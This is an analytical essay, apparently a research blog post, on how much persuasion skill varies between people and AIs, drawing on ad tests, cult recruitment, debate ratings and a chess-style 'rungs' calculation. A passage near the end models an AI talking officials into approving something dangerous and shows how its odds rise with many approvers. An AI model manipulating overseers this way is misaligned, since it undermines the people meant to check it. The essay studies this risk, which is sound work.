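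The best-known success in the field is *deep canvassing*, in which the canvasser listens without judging and asks people to talk about their own experiences. In 2016 the same two researchers reported that door-to-door conversations of this kind durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. A stranger at the door can therefore persuade people more than the null results for elections suggest. But deep canvassers were trying to change an attitude, and few voters had heard months of argument about it from both sides. Organisations can also teach deep canvassing. If everyone learns it, canvassers in general improve, but the differences between them may stay as small as before.

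### How much advertisements differ

Campaign advertisements are easier to compare than canvassers because thousands of people can watch the same video. Swayable, an American company, tests these videos for campaigns. It shows each viewer either an advertisement or a public-service film on a subject like smoking, then asks how likely they are to vote for a candidate.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 of Swayable's tests of this type from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The tests covered 617 advertisements, all for Democrats or against Republicans, and about 500,000 viewers. Campaigns couldn't hold back disappointing results, so the archive avoids the selective reporting that biases most collections of published studies.

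Each advertisement had only a few hundred viewers on average, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate real differences from chance. The table gives their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from those estimates, assuming that the advertisements' true effects follow a bell curve.

| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of ten advertisements |
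|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 2.3 | 1.4 | about 4.5 |
| 2020, Congress and other offices | 1.2 | 0.5 | about 1.9 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | about 1.4 |

(The article's text gives 1.5 for the first standard deviation. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct it to 1.4.)

The standard deviation is about half the average effect, so it is common for one advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than another. Chance could only just explain the variation in the middle row. Most of the spread remained when the researchers compared only advertisements within the same experiment, so it doesn't come mainly from some races being easier than others.

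Campaigns pay professionals to make these videos as persuasive as they can. Yet out of ten videos for the same race, the best should be 1.5 to 2 times as persuasive as the average. If the professionals were already at the ceiling, their videos would all do about equally well, so they usually fall well short of what they sometimes achieve.

The gap is large only in relative terms. In the presidential race, it is about half a point among survey respondents who have just watched the video. The researchers calculate that broadcasting an advertisement has about a hundredth of the effect seen in a survey, based on an estimate that television advertising costs $200 per additional vote.

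Even so, finding the better advertisement is worth a lot to a campaign that will show it to millions of people. A campaign with $1 million would win about 5,000 votes at $200 each. If it instead spent $60,000 making four advertisements and $60,000 testing them on 24,000 people, the prices Hewitt and colleagues assume, the remaining $880,000 would buy 4,400 votes with an average advertisement. The best of the four should be about 52% better than average, so the campaign would win about 6,700 votes if the test identified it correctly. In the researchers' simulations, the best policy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing advertisements. The best policy would have been to test nothing if advertisements had hardly differed.

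The archive doesn't show whether some advertisement makers are consistently better than others. One agency might have made most of the best videos, or every agency might produce good and bad ones in the same proportions. In the second case, messages would vary widely in quality even though none of the people writing them were consistently better than the others.

### Professionals who can't pick the winner

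Campaigns wouldn't need to test advertisements if someone could predict which ones would work. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate each video on features that academics and campaigners consider important, such as whether it was negative, made people angry, used testimonials or gave new facts about the candidate. They then checked whether any of these features predicted success.

Only one of 39 comparisons gave a statistically significant result in the same direction in every set of races where the researchers tested the feature. "Pushy" advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but didn't reliably change how people intended to vote. In the other 38 comparisons, the direction or significance of the result varied between sets of races. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on voting, depending on the set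 of races. The upper figure isn't negligible, but campaign planners can make little use of features whose effects change from one election to the next.

These features are crude, however. Nobody could predict the winner of a chess game by counting aggressive moves, because a good move depends on the position. An experienced campaigner might likewise know when to use an angry advertisement without being able to state a rule.

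Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how well various messages would work. The professionals did no better than the public across 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

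Some of this failure may be due to noise in the measurements. If the measurement errors were as large as the real differences between the messages' effects, even someone who knew every true effect would pick the measured winner of a random pair only 75% of the time. But noise doesn't explain why years of experience gave the professionals no visible advantage, since both groups judged the same messages against the same measurements.

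Predicting is also a different task from persuading. A comedian who can't tell which of two written jokes will get more laughs may still be much funnier than the audience. So the study is better evidence about the people who choose a campaign's messages than about those who talk to voters.

Professionals sometimes have an advantage. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Specialists may simply know from reading experiments that most messages have little effect. That would improve their forecasts without helping them pick the best message.

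If experience doesn't help political professionals choose messages, there may be very little to learn. Or they may never have had the chance to learn it, because an election gives a campaign only one result after hundreds of decisions. A lack of improvement with experience fits either explanation. Combined with the advertising archive, it somewhat favours the second, because some messages worked better than others and a campaign would have gained from knowing which.

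But if what works changes with every news story, campaigns may have to test each message, as they increasingly do. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest races for the House of Representatives in 2018, and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. If there is a skill to learn, people who see hundreds of test results should start to predict them better than newcomers. Repeating the prediction study with such people would be a good test of this.

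### Salespeople and therapists

Firms count every sale, and their records show that some people sell far more than others, which is evidence that experiments seem to lack. But sales totals depend on the territory, the kind of customer and the number of attempts as well as on skill. If Ann sells twice as much as Ben, for example, some or all of the difference may come from her territory, her customers or the number of attempts she made.

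| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who had asked for information | 300 | 125 |
| Customers who had not | 100 | 125 |
| Sales to the first group | 36 | 15 |
| Sales to the second group | 4 | 5 |
| Total sales | 40 | 20 |

Ann and Ben both sell to 12% of the customers who had asked for information and 4% of those who hadn't. Ann made more attempts and had better prospects, but on this evidence they are equally persuasive. She may have got her better list by working harder or by judging well who will buy. Luck also matters, because Ben's total would typically vary by four or five sales a year even if nothing else changed.

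Differences between cases can also hide skill. If a clinic sends its most difficult patients to its best psychotherapist, that therapist's results may look ordinary. Similarly, *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* points out that in everyday settings the effects of a persuader's gender, race and party are hard to separate from the situation, the relationship with the listener and the listener's prejudices.

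The best remedy is random assignment. A call centre that sends each call to whichever agent is free comes close to this, as long as it records failed calls as well as sales. Researchers can then calculate the *share of variance* due to the agent, which is the fraction of the variation in results that comes from differences between agents.

This share can look tiny even when the differences are important. Suppose that therapists account for 5% of the variance in their patients' progress, and that progress has a standard deviation of 20 points on some scale:

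1. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, or 400.
2. The therapists' part of it is 5% of 400, or 20.
3. The standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 points.

Each patient of a therapist two standard deviations above average would then gain an extra 9 points. By the same calculation, differences between persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues account for about 0.1% of the variance if the persuaders' effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and about 1% if it is 2 points.

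Therapy can last for months, so it could show what a skilled person can do with much more time than a 14-minute chat. But most patients want to change and have chosen to come, so a therapist's success wouldn't show how well the same therapist could persuade someone who resists.

### Why successes are easy to find

People who believe in a high ceiling often point to great orators, swindlers and cult leaders. Some of them had enormous influence, but they are a biased sample because people rarely write books about the ones who failed.

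If a thousand equally talented politicians each fought ten elections at even odds, about one of them would win all ten. Biographers could easily mistake that person's luck for genius. A fairer test compares a candidate's results with those of others from the same party in the same places on the same day. Someone who keeps running well ahead of their party, in different places and different years, probably has an advantage the others lack, but it could be good judgement or a famous name as much as persuasion.

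Reported frauds are also hard to interpret because a swindler can approach so many people. One who sends a million messages and fools one person in ten thousand has 100 victims, and newspapers interview the victims rather than the people who weren't fooled. Fraud does show that some people can be persuaded to act against their own interests, even to give their savings to a stranger, but it is much weaker evidence that some swindlers are better than others. A clumsy message may even help, because sceptical people don't reply and the swindler wastes no time on them.

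Stage hypnotists openly select their subjects by asking for volunteers, trying a few simple suggestions and keeping the people who respond. Hypnosis researchers often read the same script to everyone, and people still respond very differently. Those differences must come from the listeners, because the words don't change. One person's apparent power over others can therefore be mostly skill at finding the right subjects.

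### How many people joined the Unification Church

Cults are a better source of evidence, because one researcher counted how often recruitment failed. In the 1970s, many people believed that the Unification Church, whose members were called Moonies after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, could brainwash almost anyone. Parents paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed". The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church from the inside, with independent funding and a complete list of its British members.

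Its recruiters had many more means of influence than a canvasser has. Sexton (1984), reviewing Barker's book in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, writes that they never left a guest alone, gave them no time to reflect, held back important facts about the church and showered them with affection. Barker herself received a rose in San Francisco for being the "beautiful person of the weekend". Among American members, 18% admitted that they hadn't realised whose church it was until after they had joined.

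Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90% of the more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979 did not join. Most of those who joined left by choice within two years. Sexton gives more detailed figures from her book: 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

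The church's opponents called Barker an apologist, and the church had given her access, but an American study found almost the same result. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, followed 104 possible converts through 21 days of workshops. Of these, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Because only about nine people joined, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

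Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary that gives a different version of Barker's figures. Just under 25% of those who attended a two-day retreat joined for more than a week, and 5% were still full-time members after a year. Of the people who ever visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 were still members two years later. The higher joining rate among retreat attenders may come from counting only people who turned up. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists separate surveys of 1,621 people who applied to attend the workshops and 217 who attended.

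Even these people were partly willing, since all had agreed to come and many were looking for something. When Barker asked people what their ideals had been before they met the church, the answer that best distinguished members from others was that they had wanted "something" without knowing what. In Galanter's study, those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the church than those who dropped out late. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, argues that the church's religious teaching was itself a major attraction, and that most outsiders ignored this.

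The public heard little about people who went home on Sunday evening and never came back, because they had no dramatic story to tell. It heard more about recruits like Chris, who, according to The New York Review of Books, became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group and was soon selling flowers in Berkeley for a charity that didn't exist. Barker estimates that the church never had more than a few thousand members in the West in the late 1970s and 1980s. It seemed far larger because members spent long hours on busy streets, people noticed those who joined more than those who left, and the church and its opponents both had reasons to exaggerate its size.

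### What an average can hide

Barker's figures are strong evidence against irresistible persuasion, but there is a good argument that they are compatible with a high ceiling. The church asked people to give up their careers, sell flowers for long hours and marry someone the founder had chosen for them. Getting 4% of workshop guests to live like that for two years is remarkable, and it would not show up in an experiment that reports only averages.

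Suppose commitment to the church is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If 4 guests in every 100 rise by 90 points and the other 96 don't move, the average effect is 3.6 points. Random laypeople in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 4.7. A ranking by average effect would therefore put the church's recruiters below untrained members of the public, even though the recruiters had changed some people's whole lives. Such a persuader could do a great deal of good or harm by talking to enough people, despite a small average effect.

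The reply establishes that large effects are possible on some people. Attributing those effects to the persuader's skill would also require knowing how many of the 4% would have joined some other demanding group anyway, and whether some recruiters converted many more people than their colleagues did. The first is unknown because there was no control group of similar seekers who stayed away from the workshops. On the second, one of the church's Californian centres had a reputation for recruiting more effectively than the rest, but its guests may also have been easier to recruit.

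Researchers could look for rare, strong effects in data they already have. Besides comparing averages, they could count the listeners who moved by 60 points or more, and check whether most of them had talked to the same few persuaders or were spread evenly across all the persuaders. A short conversation about rail fares may not produce any shifts that large. Experiments that ask for a serious commitment would be more informative, but much harder to justify ethically.

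### A month of trying to change one man's mind

A recent anecdote illustrates how hard it is to agree on what such cases show. In 2025, the writer who later complained in a forum post about the loose definition of "superhuman persuasion" opened a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. People could bet on whether the site's users would persuade him to settle the market as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and later said he would have put his chance of holding out at about 80%.

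A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many of them tried to sway him for a month. They threatened him with bad ratings, sent him pictures of cats and promised to eat large amounts of meat if he refused. One man wrote to him every day, met him in person and said he had a bet with his own son on the result. On the last day, several people pledged money to charity. He settled the market as "yes".

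He named the donations, which came to about $4,000, as one of the main reasons, and guessed that half of that money would have gone to charity anyway. If persuasion excludes payment, much of what moved him doesn't count. But earlier in the month he had said that $10,000 in new donations would certainly be enough, and he accepted about $2,000 in new donations. The daily messages and the story about the son may have persuaded him to accept less, or he may just have started with a high price.

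He concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because every push from one side led the other side to push back. A reader objected that peer pressure works the opposite way, since the more people urge someone to drink, the more others join in. He also concluded that today's AI isn't superhuman at persuasion. The same reader pointed out that the experiment had no bearing on this, because humans had done the persuading and another target with a higher price might have produced the opposite result.

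He was also a more willing target than he sounds. He could have turned off his notifications and settled the market as "no" at the end of the month, but he didn't, because being impossible to persuade would have made the experiment pointless.

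## Persuasion measured on the same scale as chess

Persuaders have no official ratings as chess players do, but a few research groups have calculated ratings within a single experiment, using Elo's formula or a similar one. Most of these ratings measure how persuasive an argument seems, but a comparison with chess needs contests won by whoever changes people's minds more.

### Ratings for debaters

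In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. Both debaters had the text of the story and argued for different answers, and a judge who hadn't seen the story chose between the answers. Each debater could write at most 150 words per round for three rounds, so neither could win by saying much more than the other.

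Twenty debaters, built from four models, were rated by how often the judge sided with them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141 when it wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the most promising one. The older GPT-3.5 scored −60 with the same set-up. The gap of 201 points is just over one rung, so debaters can differ clearly in skill even when they all have the same number of words. However, the judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and it may have preferred arguments that resembled its own.

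When the researchers repeated the judging with other models, stronger judges spread the ratings further apart. A judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one makes all debaters look equally skilled, so the depth of persuasion depends on the listeners as well as the persuaders. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debaters also differed less when the judge could see all the text they had. Persuaders may have more room to show skill when they know something the listener doesn't.

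A persuader's rating also depends on what it has to argue. Khan and colleagues' debaters did better when defending the correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) rated each model separately on positions it had agreed with beforehand and positions it had not, and found that models were more persuasive when defending positions they agreed with. A single rating is therefore an average over the positions a debater defended.

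These contests were all between machines. In its o1 system card, OpenAI reported that its models' arguments seemed more persuasive than a randomly chosen human argument about 80% to 90% of the time, a lead of 1.3 to 2 rungs. It reserved the label "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile of humans, which is a lower bar than in chess, where "superhuman" means able to beat the world champion.

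Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, rated human and AI debaters on the same scale. Thirteen computer science students and nine AIs argued about healthcare, immigration and welfare. More than 3,000 people then read short excerpts from two debates at a time and said which speaker was more persuasive.

All nine AI debaters finished above all 13 students. On a scale from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the AI debaters ranged from 0.74 to 1 and the students from 0 to 0.65, so the students' range was about two and a half times as wide. We can't count rungs from these scores, because rescaling them removed the information about how often one debater beat another.

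Individual readers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, yet left-leaning and right-leaning readers produced nearly the same overall ranking. Part of this agreement came from the study's design, since left-leaning readers supplied about half of the judgements behind the overall ranking and everyone read excerpts from the same debates. But we would also expect this pattern if averaging cancels out the noise in individual judgements.

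Seeming persuasive is only one way to succeed in a debate. The student who ranked first under formal rules, where a speaker loses by conceding or withdrawing a claim, ranked 15th out of 22 in the readers' ranking. Neither ranking measures whether anyone's opinion changed.

### A contest over changed minds

Suppose two persuaders each talk to *n* listeners who are similar on average, and whoever shifts opinion more on average wins. The chance that the better persuader wins depends on the gap between their persuasive effects (Δ), the number of listeners, and the random variation between conversations (σ).

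1. The result of one conversation varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ.
2. The average of *n* conversations varies less, with a standard deviation of σ/√n.
3. Both persuaders' averages vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2/√n.
4. The better persuader loses only if chance favours the other by more than Δ.

This gives:

chance that the better persuader wins = Φ(Δ√n / (σ√2))

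Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. It reaches 75%, the threshold for one rung, at 0.6745. Therefore:

rungs = Δ√n / (σ√2 × 0.6745)

If σ is 20 points, this simplifies to Δ√n / 19.1. The square root arises for the same reason as in the formula for backgammon matches. With a gap of two rungs, the better persuader has a 91% chance of winning, compared with 90% under Elo's formula, so the two scales agree closely over small gaps.

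Nobody seems to have published a count of rungs for persuasion, so the counts below are new calculations from the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, assuming a σ of 20. By the rule Robertie proposed in The Gammon Press, a contest should last four to five hours to match chess. A contest here is therefore 19 conversations of 14 minutes each, which take just under four and a half hours.

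| Gap | Points | Rungs, 1 conversation each | Rungs, 19 each | Rungs, 1,060 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople to AI | 8.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Random laypeople to coached elite debaters | 5.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Best individual human estimate to AI | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because they come from analyses that give slightly different figures for the AI's effect.)

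With one listener each, the AI would beat a random layperson only 61% of the time, but over 19 conversations it would win 90%. With about 1,060 conversations each, the gap would be 14 rungs, as large as Robertie's gap between a chess beginner and the world champion.

In a contest as long as a game of chess, persuasion looks shallow. The human range is 1.1 rungs, compared with 14 for chess and 8 for backgammon. The AI leads the best human estimate by 0.9 rungs, while chess engines lead the world champion by about four. The AI's advantage over humans also varied by topic, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy issues, or from 0.7 to 2.2 rungs over 19 conversations.

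The true σ could be somewhat higher or lower than 20. Among the 1,500 people in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, opinions had a standard deviation of 25 to 26 points before anyone tried to change them. If σ were that large, a listener's starting opinion would be almost no help in predicting their final one, so 25 is a sensible upper limit. The next table shows how much σ matters.

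| | σ = 15 | σ = 20 | σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople to AI, 19 conversations each | 2.5 rungs | 1.9 rungs | 1.5 rungs |
| Laypeople to coached debaters, 19 each | 1.5 rungs | 1.1 rungs | 0.9 rungs |
| Best human estimate to AI, 19 each | 1.2 rungs | 0.9 rungs | 0.7 rungs |
| Conversations each for laypeople to AI to be 14 rungs | about 600 | about 1,060 | about 1,660 |

None of these values would make persuasion look like chess in a contest of four to five hours.

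### Where the ladder starts and ends

Part of the difference from chess comes from who took part in the experiments. Robertie's ladder starts with someone who has just learned the rules, while the random laypeople were adults who had been persuading people all their lives. A better match for the chess beginner might be a persuader who has no effect. From there, the ladder over 19 conversations would have 2.2 rungs up to the coached debaters and about three up to the AI, still far fewer than backgammon has.

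The skill of the best human persuaders is even less certain, because the highest individual estimate, 9.9 points, is little more than a group average. Hackenburg and colleagues also calculated scores without pulling them towards that average, and three of the 318 people then scored significantly higher than the AI. If everyone had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have done so by chance, so most were clearly worse. But one or two may have been as good, in which case the AI's lead over the best human would be close to zero.

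Measuring the machines' lead over the best human as a share of the human range allows a comparison that doesn't depend on σ or on the number of listeners. The lead is about 30% of the human range in chess and about 60% in Go. In persuasion, the AI's 4.0-point lead is about 80% of the distance from random laypeople to the coached debaters, or about 40% of the distance from no effect to the best human estimate. If that estimate is right, AI has already extended the range in persuasion by at least as large a proportion as engines have in chess. The human range in persuasion was much narrower to begin with, when the contest lasts as long as a game of chess.

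### The same skill with one listener or a million

The number of rungs grows with the number of listeners because a smaller difference is enough to put two persuaders a rung apart. They must differ by 19 points with one listener each, 4.4 points with 19, 0.6 with 1,060, and 0.02 with a million.

So persuasion is shallow for one conversation and deep for a campaign of thousands, even though the persuaders' skills are the same in both. Chess avoids this ambiguity only because players agree that a contest is one game. Deca-chess drops that convention, and the ambiguity returns. Persuasion has no standard contest, so calling it deep or shallow doesn't mean much without specifying the number of listeners.

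If every persuader were equally good, Δ and the number of rungs would both be zero, however many people they talked to. But when persuaders differ even trivially, a large enough audience can put many rungs between them. With a million listeners each, a persuader whose average effect was just 0.1 points larger would be five rungs ahead.

A gap of 14 rungs also doesn't mean that there are persuaders on every rung. If each persuader has 1,060 conversations per contest, filling every rung would require a chain of people and machines about 0.6 points apart, and nobody has identified one. Each human in the chain would have to talk for about 247 hours to complete a single contest.

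### One official or an electorate

The worry that an AI might talk an official into approving something dangerous concerns one conversation, or a few. Over so few conversations, the gap of 0.4 rungs between a layperson and the AI is reassuring, because luck and the official's own character would usually matter more than the persuader's skill.

But the AI needs to get the official to say yes, not beat another persuader. Suppose the official's support for a request starts at 10 out of 100, and they will approve it at 50. If they responded like an average volunteer, with a σ of 20, a random layperson would have about a 4% chance of success and the AI about 10%. A guarded official would probably respond less than a volunteer.

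The chance of getting approval rises if any one of several officials can give it. With 20 such officials who reacted independently, the layperson would succeed with at least one about 55% of the time, and the AI about 87%. A small advantage with each official can therefore matter a lot when an organisation has many who can give approval, even if none of them is easy to persuade.

An electorate is different because noise almost disappears when averaged over many conversations. If two campaigns each held thousands of conversations, one using the AI and the other using laypeople, the AI's campaign would nearly always shift opinion more. Whether it won the election would depend on the size of the shift and how close the vote was.

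The number of rungs would also depend on whether voters listened. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. If only one in ten of the people contacted had the conversation, the average gap of 8.2 points would fall to 0.82 across everyone contacted. Each campaign would then need to contact about 106,000 people, rather than 1,060, for the gap to be 14 rungs.

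The fading of persuasion over time has a similar effect. Ten months after the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only 1.5 points. If σ were still 20, each side would need about 32,000 listeners for that lead to amount to 14 rungs.

Judging persuaders by their average effect leaves out one of an AI's biggest advantages, its ability to hold many conversations at once. In the four and a half hours that a coached debater needs for 19 conversations, the same AI could have a thousand. Adding up the changes in opinion gives about 180 points for the debater and 13,900 for the AI, and most of that difference comes from the number of conversations.

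### When persuaders suit different listeners

The formula assumes that one persuader is better than another by the same amount with everyone. Robinson and colleagues make a similar assumption in their ratings, and they warn that persuasiveness may depend on the topic, the opponent and the context.

Suppose Ann moves half of all listeners by 16 points and has no effect on the rest, while Beth moves only the other half, also by 16 points. Both have an average effect of 8 points, so they are zero rungs apart. Among the listeners Ann moves, she is 3.7 rungs ahead of Beth over 19 conversations, and Beth is equally far ahead among the others. A persuader who could tell which approach each listener needed would move everyone by 16 points and be 1.8 rungs above them both. If real persuaders are like this, a ladder based on averages makes persuasion look shallower than it is.

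### How much of the possible movement persuaders achieve

Rungs compare persuaders only with each other. The share of the possible movement that a persuader achieves measures how close they come to the best conceivable result, and calculating it doesn't require a contest.

Volunteers' opinions in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* started at about 50 out of 100 on average. If listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues started at about the same level, they could have moved by at most about 50 points on average. The AI moved them 13.9 points, which would be 28% of that maximum, compared with 19% for the coached debaters and 9% for the random laypeople. The AI's share would be 23% if listeners had started at 40, and 35% if they had started at 60. Ten months later, the AI's remaining effect was about 4% of the possible movement.

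Most listeners could still have moved a long way towards full agreement, so the upper limit of the scale can't be the main reason human persuaders scored so close together.

But this doesn't show that anyone could achieve much more. A high jumper who clears 2.4 metres in a hall with a ten-metre roof has used only 24% of the available height, but human legs can't get anyone near the roof, however much they train. Persuasion may have a similar limit, set by how far listeners will change their minds.

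The result depends heavily on how many listeners nobody could persuade. In the experiments with GPT-5 that tracked opinions message by message, 44 of 84 people's opinions barely changed. If nobody could persuade that proportion of listeners, the largest possible average shift would be about 24 points, and the AI would already achieve 58% of that.
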